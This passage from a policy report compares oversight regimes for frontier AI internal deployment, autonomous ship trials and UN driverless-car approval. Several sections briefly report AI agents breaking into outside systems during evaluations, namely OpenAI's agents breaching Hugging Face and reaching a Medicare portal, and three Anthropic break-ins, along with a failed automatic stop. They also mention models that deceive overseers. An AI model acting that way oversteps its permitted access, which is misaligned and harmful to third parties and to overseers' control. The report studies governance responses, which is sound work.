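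Second, the rules require companies to assess a model at fixed points, but an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary.

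The third gap is information, because officials learn about an internal model mainly from its developer, while customers, researchers and journalists all notice what a public model does. Officials may have the power to demand documents, but they first have to know that the model exists.

| | EU Act and Code | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Probably, if the company puts the model into service in the EU | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Same as California |
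| What prompts a new assessment? | A material change, as the company judges it | The company's own criteria, plus quarterly summaries | Same as California |
| What do officials receive? | The general safety framework; the detailed report is due only when the model goes on the market | Confidential summaries of internal-use risks, without the test data | The same summaries, plus registration of the developer |
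| How fast must it report incidents? | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

Kwon and Casper described the law as of January 2026. Since then, the European Commission has gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models. New York will learn from registration which companies to ask, but not which models those companies run.

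The three models METR found at Anthropic illustrate these gaps. Staff were using at least one of them extensively, on any ordinary reading of that word, so Anthropic should have covered them in its summaries to California. Those summaries are confidential, and Anthropic did not have to report on the models publicly because it had not released them. It was finishing a new model roughly every five or six weeks, so a quarterly summary could be two models out of date by the time the next summary arrived.

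Companies also have some freedom to decide what their frameworks cover. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California and EU rules. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and it covers risks from circumventing oversight in internal models only "in some cases".

### Earlier proposals for internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published before California and New York had legislated, proposed ways to govern internal deployment. Companies would extend their safety frameworks to internal use, including tests for models that deceive their overseers. They would also write down who may use an internal model and for what, and appoint a team to apply these policies and a board to oversee that team. Finally, they would share key facts with government and prepare emergency plans with officials.

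California and New York have adopted part of this. Their laws require companies' frameworks to cover internal use, and the quarterly summaries give officials some of the information. The White House Accord promises board committees similar to the proposed oversight board, but it is voluntary. Companies still largely set their own policies on who may use an internal model, and neither state's law requires joint emergency plans.

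Stix and colleagues worried mainly that a misaligned model might take part in AI research and that a company might gain great power without outsiders noticing. Their proposals are less suited to what went wrong in the summer of 2026, because a company with a good policy on which staff may use a model could still misconfigure a test.

In his November essay, Amodei called for risk assessments that cover models used internally, Scripps News reported. On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend stronger safety laws within two months, as part of an effort towards a "kill switch" for rogue models. The order did not itself give developers new duties.

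### Notice and safety cases

OpenAI has asked for a law requiring developers to give affected parties prompt written notice if a model gets past those parties' security during development or evaluation and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 9 September 2026). Under guidelines for trials of autonomous ships, organisers are already expected to inform third parties.

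The duty would clearly have covered Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the Medicare portal, since OpenAI could have argued that access to a statistics site was not material. The duty also calls for "prompt" notice without specifying a number of days. Two weeks after Lehane's post, Albanese announced an incident that was about three months old. Companies can notify the people their agents have affected without a law requiring it.

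In the same month, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should precede each frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases normally support a decision to deploy a system. Before training, there is no finished system to test, so the safety case would have to rely on evidence about the setting, for example that the network is sealed, that someone will read the alerts and that the run can be stopped. It would also have to predict the new model's behaviour from the previous model's, which becomes less reliable the more the two models differ.

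The timing makes sense because a model can act on outside systems while it is still in training. In September, OpenAI already required an alignment test for Astra, but later, before wider internal use. A test at that point doesn't address what a model does during training.

There is little evidence yet on whether safety cases for training would work. OpenAI showed in August that it can hold back a training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening isolation, network access and permissions at the time. On 9 September, Lehane listed stronger isolation and wider monitoring among the improvements, but the automatic stop failed on 20 September.

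Writing a safety case might have led someone to test the stop, or the writer might simply have asserted that it worked. The outcome depends largely on who reviews the argument and whether they can reject it. Smaller British air traffic control organisations typically needed the regulator to approve their safety arguments, but no US regulator has that role for AI training.

### Evaluators inside the company

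METR, an outside evaluator, assessed agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the month ending on 16 March. The activity that led to the July breach of Hugging Face began in May, after that period. The Decoder reported that after the breach, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

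Embedded evaluators are meant to be present when such things happen. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who work inside the company, observe models during training and talk directly to staff. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team this kind of access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

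Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three access tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and its partnership with Accenture complicates their independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

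The best evidence so far comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff reported a far larger, twelvefold gain, probably because self-reports are unreliable and because speeding up one person's tasks does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

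In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it disagrees with the company on an important point, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This shows that an outsider with deep access can publish an unwelcome conclusion.

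But readers cannot easily check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. The arrangement also gives METR no power to stop a test or a training run. An evaluator who noticed agents attacking a stranger's network could raise the alarm, but Anthropic's staff would have to act on it.

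### The 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic announced an experimental limit on its own use of new models in an essay by its CEO, Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the essay recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

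There are no results yet, but the direct effect on speed will probably be small, because researchers can continue with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make their work 10 per cent faster, they lose the equivalent of 1.4 days' work by waiting 14 days, and 6 to 9 days' work by waiting 60 to 90 days.

A 60-day wait would also prevent each new model from helping to build the next one, because at the pace METR found, Anthropic would finish training the next model before the wait was over. With a 14-day wait, a new model can still contribute to its successor for three or four weeks.

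Anthropic's wait between the end of a model's training and its first use in capability research is one of the few numerical rules that any developer has set for internal use. An inspector could check it by comparing the two dates, but both are open to dispute. The end of training may be unclear because a company can keep training a model while its staff use it. The first use in capability research can be unclear too. If an engineer uses a new model on day three to fix a fault in the training software, Anthropic has to decide whether that counts.

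Two weeks could also give safety staff time to examine a model before it gets wider access. But the limit applies only to research on more capable models, so Anthropic can run evaluations from the first day. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three break-ins all happened during evaluations.

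## Autonomous ships: trial guidelines without tests

In June 2019 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, approved voluntary guidelines for trials of maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate with little or no human control. The three-page *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* (2019) are precautionary, because a ship needs a government's permission before it joins a trial. They are also goal-based, because they state how safe a trial should be but do not prescribe any test. In 2026 the IMO adopted a much longer code, also voluntary for now, for putting such ships into service.

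### What the guidelines ask for

The guidelines define a trial as an experiment, or series of experiments, run over a limited period to evaluate another way of performing a function or meeting a requirement in the IMO's existing rules. The alternative would have to protect safety, security and the environment at least as well as those rules do. For example, if a rule calls for a person on watch, a company may try cameras and software instead, as long as other vessels are at least as well protected.

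The trial itself must meet the same standard from the first day, even though the company is running it to find out whether its system is as safe as a human watch. This is possible only if something other than the new system provides the safety, such as officers on the bridge who can take over, or empty water around the ship.

Under the guidelines, organisers should identify the risks and make them "as low as reasonably practicable and acceptable". "As low as reasonably practicable" is the British workplace standard, but without the court case that gives it some meaning in Britain, so officials in two countries could weigh cost against risk quite differently. The words "and acceptable" add a second condition, so a trial should not go ahead if the risk is still too high after the company has taken every reasonable precaution.

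Trial organisers need permission from the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, and where necessary from the coastal or port state whose waters they will use. Shipowners can choose where to register, so a company that finds one flag state too demanding can approach another. The coastal state's permission is therefore the better protection for local fishing boats and ferries, but far from land only the flag state decides.

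During the trial, qualified people should operate the ship, on board or remotely, and be able to see how it is performing and what its automated systems base their judgements on. Organisers should keep evaluating safety and suspend or stop the trial if "safety parameters are exceeded". They should also take reasonable steps to inform third parties the trial might affect. A ferry company on the same route would therefore hear about the trial beforehand, whereas Hugging Face learned only after OpenAI's agents had broken in that they were under test.

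### What the guidelines leave open

The IMO guidelines set no limit on how long a "limited period" may last, how close the ship may come to other vessels, or how many mistakes its software may make before the trial has failed. They also do not specify who sets the safety parameters. One organiser could choose to stop the trial if the ship came within 500 metres of another vessel, while another could choose 50 metres, and both would be following the guidelines unless the flag state or coastal state objected.

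There is a reasonable case for leaving out a universal distance, because the guidelines cover both small survey boats and large container ships, and trials of anything from a single sensor to a whole ship. A margin that suits a container ship, which can need kilometres to stop, would keep a survey boat out of most harbours. But the IMO could have required each organiser to write down its own figures and have the authority approve them before the trial. The guidelines call only for each trial to have a specified scope and objective.

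The guidelines also set no test for moving from the trial to ordinary service. Suppose a company completes 200 crossings without a collision and wants to start carrying cargo commercially with a smaller crew. The guidelines do not specify whether that record is enough or, if not, what would be. The company could ask its flag state for an exemption from the existing rules or extend the trial.

### The unions' objection

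The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents seafarers' unions, had anticipated this second possibility. In February 2019, while the IMO was still working on the guidelines, ITF's *Comments and proposals for interim guidelines for MASS trials* (2019) pointed to a treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. The treaty lets a flag state authorise trials of automated systems, although a coastal state can keep them out of its waters by registering an objection with the IMO. The federation read the treaty as allowing ships to use such systems indefinitely as long as the trials follow IMO guidelines, which would make the guidelines the "de facto" regime for autonomous ships until binding rules arrived.

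In 1991 the IMO issued provisional guidelines for trials in which the officer in charge of the watch was also the only lookout after dark, so a second person was not needed on the bridge at night. The IMO did not end these trials until 1998. From this precedent, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) concluded that guidelines for autonomous ships could also stay in effect for a long time and cover many ships.

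The precedent is good evidence that a provisional measure can last for years, but weaker evidence that a trial regime becomes permanent, because the IMO did end this one. The federation gave no figures on how many ships took part or whether they had more accidents. But its prediction about duration has held up, since the 2019 guidelines have now lasted longer than the lookout trials did and are still "interim". According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a working group considered a proposal to review them and concluded that this was outside its remit.

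The federation argued that the guidelines could be short and simple if a ship under trial still met every existing rule, with a full crew and conventional equipment, because its safety would not depend on the new system. It warned that if governments exempted the ship from those rules, the guidelines would have to set a standard of performance equal to a conventional ship's, and that writing one would be a major task. Despite this warning, the IMO adopted short, simple guidelines and let flag states grant exemptions.

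| What the ITF proposed | What the IMO adopted |
|---|---|
| Ships on trial comply with all mandatory rules, with a crew able to run the ship if the system fails | Ships comply with the "intent" of the rules, and the flag state decides on exemptions |
| No reduction in crew on account of a system that has no performance standard | Organisers meet the "intent" of the minimum crew requirements |
| People who control a ship from shore hold senior seafarers' certificates for that class of ship | Operators are "appropriately qualified" |
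| Organisers record every human intervention and share whether the trial met its goal | Authorities are "encouraged" to report results, and organisers to share relevant information |

The adopted wording (see the third row) lets a flag state either require a captain's certificate for a shore-based operator or accept a short course on the control software.

### The case for general guidelines

Governments had settled on a general approach before the federation made its proposals. In 2018, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee noted provisional principles for the guidelines, including that they should be "generic, not too technical or prescriptive". IMO records that delegations finishing the new code in 2026 favoured similar restraint so that it would not create unintended regulatory barriers, particularly where technology and operating experience are still developing.

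This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted a numerical pass mark in 2019. The federation acknowledged that no standards existed for comparing autonomous ships with conventional ones, so any figure would have been largely a guess. A full crew would also limit what a trial could show. If an engine-room fire breaks out with 15 people aboard, they will put it out, and nobody will learn how the ship would have performed without them.

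It is a weaker answer to what the federation actually proposed, which was a staged deployment. Ships would first run the new systems with a full crew and log each intervention. Governments would relax the rules only after the systems had operated long enough for the IMO to write performance standards. This plan would not have needed a pass mark at the start. Logging the interventions would have cost very little compared with the crew and given governments some of the experience they lacked.

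### How European guidelines fill some of the gaps

The European Commission's *EU Operational Guidelines for Trials of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2020) turn the IMO's goals into a procedure that a national authority can follow. The Commission drew them up with member states and the European Maritime Safety Agency, and they are not binding either. Suppose a company wants to test collision-avoidance software on a small cargo ship off a European coast.

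The company and the authority would first agree on where the trial takes place. The authority can designate a test area or set up a safety zone that moves with the ship and is closed to unauthorised vessels. It should prefer areas with little or moderate traffic at first, and the European Maritime Safety Agency can supply maps of traffic density. Trials may move to busier waters as the technology and the law develop. This gives them a rough order of stages, but the guidelines contain no criteria that a company must meet before making that move. The documents behind the guidelines include a Finnish paper for the IMO on establishing an international test area called Jaakonmeri.

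In its application, the company would list the tasks that the software will take over from the crew. It would submit proof of insurance, a test plan with the number of repetitions, and plans for emergencies, cyberattacks, pollution and salvage. It would also name one contact person who can be reached throughout the trial and has the authority to abort it. If the ship is remotely controlled, a support vessel has to be in the area in case the link fails completely.

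The risk assessment has two phases. The company first screens for hazards that need closer study, then examines those hazards and their consequences. The listed hazards include breakdowns, collisions, and operators who trust the automation too much or do not notice what is happening. A trial rule that properly addressed these operator errors might have dealt with the inattentive monitor in the Arizona car crash.

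The authority can approve the assessment, approve it with extra conditions, put it on hold while asking for more information, or return it, with reasons, for resubmission. Outright refusal is not listed, but the authority should authorise the trial only if its evaluation is positive, so it can keep returning a bad application.

An authority can set numerical limits in the permit. The European Commission lists factors that an authority may limit, including the degree of autonomy, trials at night or in poor visibility, the number of trials running at once, and the use of a guard vessel. For the cargo ship, an authority might allow tests only in daylight, with visibility of at least three nautical miles and one guard vessel, and order a stop whenever another ship came within 500 metres. These figures are invented, but an inspector could enforce them. The permit would then be prescriptive, even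 though the guidelines are goal-based.

The power to stop a trial is also much clearer than in the IMO's text. If there is an imminent risk to life, property, navigation or the environment, the authority must demand that the company suspend or end the trial. Depending on the risks, the local vessel traffic service, roughly the equivalent of air traffic control for ships, should be able to give the same order. A monitoring system can alert officials when another vessel enters the test area or the ship on trial leaves it. The authority must never take command of the ship, so it depends on the company's contact person to answer and act.

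After the trial, the company should give the authority a final report on whether it met its objectives. The report may include the distance sailed and the circumstances in which a person had to intervene, which is close to what the unions wanted. But other interested parties may see parts of the report only if the company consents. The unions had complained that companies mostly publicised their successes, and a company can still do so under the European guidelines.

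The European guidelines also leave the unions' main worry unresolved. On the application form, a company can choose either a single session or an "unlimited" duration for the same kind of experiment. The guidelines set no pass mark and do not describe how a ship moves from trial into service. An authority could write a time limit and a condition for the next stage into the permit, but it is not required to.

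### The MASS Code

The IMO addressed the move into service in May 2026 with its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The Code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions where the flag state considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient. Governments may apply it voluntarily from 1 July 2026.

Its first two parts contain the introduction and principles for every ship, which cover certificates, risk assessment, crew and software. IMO describes their provisions as prescriptive, and some of them are easy to check. Every ship should have a human master at all times, and the master must be on board if anyone else is. Ships should keep their electronic records for at least 30 days. But much of the second part consists of goals, such as keeping software "transparent and explainable" at all stages of its life.

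Each chapter of the third part starts with a goal, breaks it down into functional requirements, and where appropriate adds the performance that the IMO expects. In the chapter on navigation, the goal is to "provide for safe navigation". One functional requirement is that the navigation system must have a means of acting to prevent collisions. The IMO expects decisions to change course or speed to be timely and within safe operating limits, and it expects that avoiding one collision will not create another intolerable risk.

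Each layer gives an inspector a better idea of what to look for, but the navigation chapter doesn't specify a distance or a reaction time, so two experts could watch the same manoeuvre and disagree about whether it was timely. The collision regulations for human officers are also vague, calling for action "in ample time", but those officers have passed examinations and served at sea. Other expectations in the chapter are easier to test. For example, a person must be able to override the navigation system immediately, using independent controls, and an inspector can try this during a voyage.

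### From provisional to full certificate

Unlike the 2019 guidelines, the Code requires approval between trial and service. The approval process has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. By the end of the second step, the design should be clear enough for the company and the flag state to set testable performance criteria. The company also submits its test plan at this point, before the full-scale tests begin.

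The ship can then receive a provisional certificate, which lets it begin operating while the tests continue. The company can get one before the full-scale test only if it has tested the individual systems and the flag state has accepted the results of any simulations. Simulation can support the full-scale test but should not replace it. The flag state decides how long the certificate lasts and where the ship may go. The ship should have extra safeguards during the tests that the final design may not have, such as a different mode of operation, so a ship meant to sail without a crew could carry one during the tests.

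The full certificate requires a survey. Before the survey, the company must complete tests showing that the ship meets the requirements agreed for its approval. The basic standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the company and the flag state agree on more specific criteria for each ship. For example, the Code's template for describing a ship's limits includes a ship that may operate with no more than "X" other ships within six nautical miles, and the company proposes the value of X.

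The checks continue after the ship enters service. If a change alters how the ship is meant to operate, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. Major software updates call for another survey. A control centre approved for one ship may need a new review before its staff take on a second. Doctronic's agreement with Utah had no comparable rule for updates.

The flag state determines how strict the approval is, because it can accept a different approval process or agree to waive chapters of the third part. A maritime authority with its own software engineers might question a company's choice of X, while one without them might have to accept it. Delegations at the May session warned that many developing countries have limited technical expertise for overseeing these ships. Some of the largest ship registries belong to developing countries, such as Panama and Liberia.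 To make up for limited expertise, a flag state can have a recognised outside organisation issue the full certificate. A ship that changes flag needs a new certificate, but a company can still choose a lenient flag state from the start.

### The timetable for binding rules

Published dates for a mandatory code differ, mainly because the IMO has changed its plans. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported that the IMO would adopt the voluntary version in the second half of 2024 and bring the mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. The IMO adopted the voluntary version at a session in May 2026. It now expects governments to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The earlier road map on the IMO's *Autonomous shipping* page gives the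 same dates, so the four-year delay predates the May session.

Some announcements add to the confusion. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) states that the Code "entered into force as a non-mandatory code" on 1 July 2026. A shipowner could easily take this to mean the Code is already binding.

The mandatory code may enter into force later than 2032. Several delegations in May called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, though it may revisit that target. If the code does enter into force in January 2032, the IMO's only dedicated rules for autonomous ships will by then have been voluntary for more than twelve years.

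The IMO wants to use part of this time as an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. Japan, which is already running trials with four ships and two remote operations centres to prepare for commercial use, proposed a standard feedback form for these reports. One Sea, an industry association, asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. Industry and the unions therefore agree at least on the need for systematic records, although they may not want the same things recorded.

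The working group ran out of time in May to discuss how the phase should operate, and the committee put the question on the agenda for December 2026. The data companies report will affect what the mandatory code can contain. If they report hours sailed, near misses and every time a person took over, the IMO could compare ships and decide whether some of the goals should become numerical limits. It will have little basis for setting those limits in 2030 if each company reports only that its trial succeeded.

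## UN rules for driverless cars: approval by safety case

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated cars, buses and lorries on 24 June 2026. The forum is the part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) where several dozen countries agree on vehicle standards. The rules come in two parallel documents, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both require the manufacturer to make a safety case for its vehicle, but differ in who has to accept it.

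The rules apply to systems that do all the driving, including steering, braking and signalling. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, they do not cover systems that only assist a driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the forum also amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they still work for vehicles without normal driver controls.

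### Type approval and self-certification

In the EU, a national authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and can then sell them without waiting for government approval. If regulators later find a safety defect, they can order a recall.

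UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's type approvals. The global technical regulation (GTR) belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, and it has to work under both systems.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who accepts the safety case | The approval authority that the manufacturer applies to | Depends on national law; under self-certification, the manufacturer |
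| Effect in other countries | They recognise the approval, unless they have opted out of the regulation | None, until each country adopts a rule of its own |
| Earliest start | 30 January 2027 | Depends on each country |

UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, but the UN Regulation will take longer. In a formal notice, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months from 30 July to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect as soon as that period ends, except in countries that have objected or chosen to wait.

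The GTR creates a weaker obligation. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start a process for bringing all or part of a GTR into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" would fit badly with that requirement.

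As electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out, the two documents give countries a common basis for issuing their own approvals. Neither document automatically allows a driverless car onto public roads.

### What the manufacturer must produce

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi that will work in cities, by day and night, but not in snow. The conditions in which the taxi is meant to drive are called its operational design domain. The company must describe them in detail, including the types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. Its evidence must cover all of these conditions, and evidence from dry streets will not support a later extension to snow.

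The company also needs a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road, and is regularly audited by independent people inside and outside the company. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, already requires a certificate for this system before it grants type approval under the EU's earlier rules, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

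Officials are still writing guidance on how to interpret these requirements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises two proposals from July 2026. One replaced the expectation that companies actively develop staff competence through structured training with a reference to "the existence and maintenance of SMS [safety management system] training plans". The other referred to the existence of communication channels rather than to "effective" ones. An auditor can check more easily whether a training plan exists than whether it works.

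Next, the company has to show that its test environments are credible. A simulator can run thousands of night-time pedestrian crossings in a day, but if its simulated cameras pick out dark clothing better than the real ones do, the results will be too favourable. To check this, the company could stage 50 of the same crossings on a test track and compare where the real and simulated taxis brake. The authority needs to know the simulator's limits to judge how far to trust its results.

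The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. The British lawyer Gardner (2026) notes that no single method is enough. Simulation can cover events too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a child running out from behind a bus. Track tests show how the real vehicle brakes and steers, and public roads produce situations that nobody thought to simulate. The evidence must cover ordinary driving, critical situations and system failures, such as a dead sensor.

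The safety case combines all of this and must show that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk. The taxi must also drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Finally, the company must monitor its taxis in service, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and update its list of hazards with what it learns. Each vehicle needs a recorder that stores safety data in a standard format and protects it from tampering, so that investigators do not have to rely on the company's account of a crash.

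### How safe is a careful driver?

The standard of a competent and careful driver is easier to picture than "unreasonable risk", but it still leaves companies much choice. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The proposal accepts different approaches, such as comparing the system with a model of a reference driver, or defining the behaviour expected of a careful driver and testing for it.

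The choice of reference driver can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a taxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, and the taxi hits them. A reference driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared would stop in about 28 metres, so the taxi has done worse than a careful human. If the company assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the reference driver needs about 35 metres and also hits the pedestrian, so the crash counts as one that a careful human could not have avoided. An assessor who does not examine the company's assumptions could easily miss that the extra half second changed the result.

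### Who assesses the evidence

Under the UN Regulation, the authority that grants the approval judges the evidence. The European Union regulation on automated vehicles also lets authorities use technical services, which are outside testing bodies. The assessors can question whether a test environment is suitable and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also lists confirmatory testing, in which assessors run their own tests to check the manufacturer's claims.

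If the authority is not convinced, it can refuse approval, and the company cannot sell the taxi where the law requires approval. The company can improve its evidence and apply again. In principle it could also apply to a more lenient authority in another country, much as a shipowner can choose a flag state, because the members of the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals.

Countries that recognise an approval have less control than the country that granted it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Swiss delegate asked whether one paragraph on the authorities' competencies also applied to the recognising countries, and a British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority that had granted the approval. A Swiss official with doubts about a taxi approved in another country would therefore probably have to persuade that country's authority to act.

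The United States has no federal regulation for automated driving systems and does not require federal approval for them, although individual states can set conditions, as California does with test mileage. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027 and may extend that deadline. Until Congress or NHTSA adopts binding rules, a company that writes a poor safety case, or none, breaks no federal rule. NHTSA can still act against a defect, but usually only once the vehicles are on the road.

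### The numbers that remain

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the group drafting the rules told the World Forum that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the record of that session.

Most of the requirements for driving are qualitative. Sidley quotes one that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and another that it must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. A single crash caused by the system would break the first rule, but no company can prove before launch that its taxis will never cause one. In practice, the assessor has to decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable, and Sidley found no quantitative performance requirement in the draft that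 would settle this.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a May amendment to the draft GTR proposed a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared when the system stops driving normally and brings the vehicle to a safer state. A car braking at that rate from 50 km/h stops in about 24 metres. The amendment also proposed that the recorder store camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version later that month.

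An inspector could check both figures with a test car and a stopwatch. But the figures cover only how a vehicle stops and what it records, so a driverless taxi could meet both and still hit too many cyclists.

Monitoring may eventually produce more useful numbers. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on warning signs that could reveal a dangerous system before it has many crashes. The data covered 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the measure would identify the crash about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832.

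Authorities could use such measures to detect when a software update has made a fleet follow other cars too closely. The measures would be less useful as thresholds for approval, because crashes are so rare that even a good indicator will mostly raise false alarms, and because a machine that reacts faster than a person may be able to follow more closely without extra danger.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

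Britain has written a similar standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for judging whether it is safe enough. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them.

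A system can meet one of these aims but not the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that average drivers injure someone 10 times in every 10 million miles and careful, competent drivers do so 6 times. A system that injures someone 8 times over the same distance would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would still be less safe than careful, competent ones. By requiring both aims, the Act rules out approving a mediocre system on the grounds that many human drivers are worse.

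The principles still have to be made specific enough for an assessor to check. For example, "give cyclists enough room" is too vague to test, but Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles an hour. An assessor could measure that gap on a track and in road data. A testable principle is much harder to write for a busy junction where a careful driver sometimes edges forward and sometimes waits. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain.

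Gardner expects the UN rules to be central to the technical requirements for approval, with Britain adding its own authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy an approval authority under the UN rules and still fail to get authorisation in Britain. In July 2026 he wrote that the focus would now turn to the secondary legislation, guidance and procedures this requires.

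In June 2025 the government announced that companies could run small pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026, ahead of the Act's full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Act provides for passenger service permits, which must specify the area, the vehicles and the period they cover. A permit for 20 taxis in two London boroughs for a year, for example, would firmly limit the public's exposure to risk. It could also give officials some experience of driverless vehicles on British roads before they had to apply the safety principles to larger fleets.

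### Can assessors judge the argument?

An assessor can approve a safety case responsibly only if they understand the system well enough to notice what the company has left out. Some developers are making this harder by using a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. Japan raised the problem with the drafting group in October 2026. It acknowledged that these "end-to-end" systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive high-definition maps. But people can see little of how the model makes decisions, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may not be able to find the cause of a crash.

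End-to-end systems undermine one of the four claims in the British safety case for air traffic software, that each requirement can be traced to the design. In an older automated car, an assessor could follow the requirement to stop for pedestrians through the software that detects them and the software that plans the braking. An end-to-end system may have no identifiable part that does either job. The assessor then has to rely mainly on test results, for which the UN deliberately set no pass marks.

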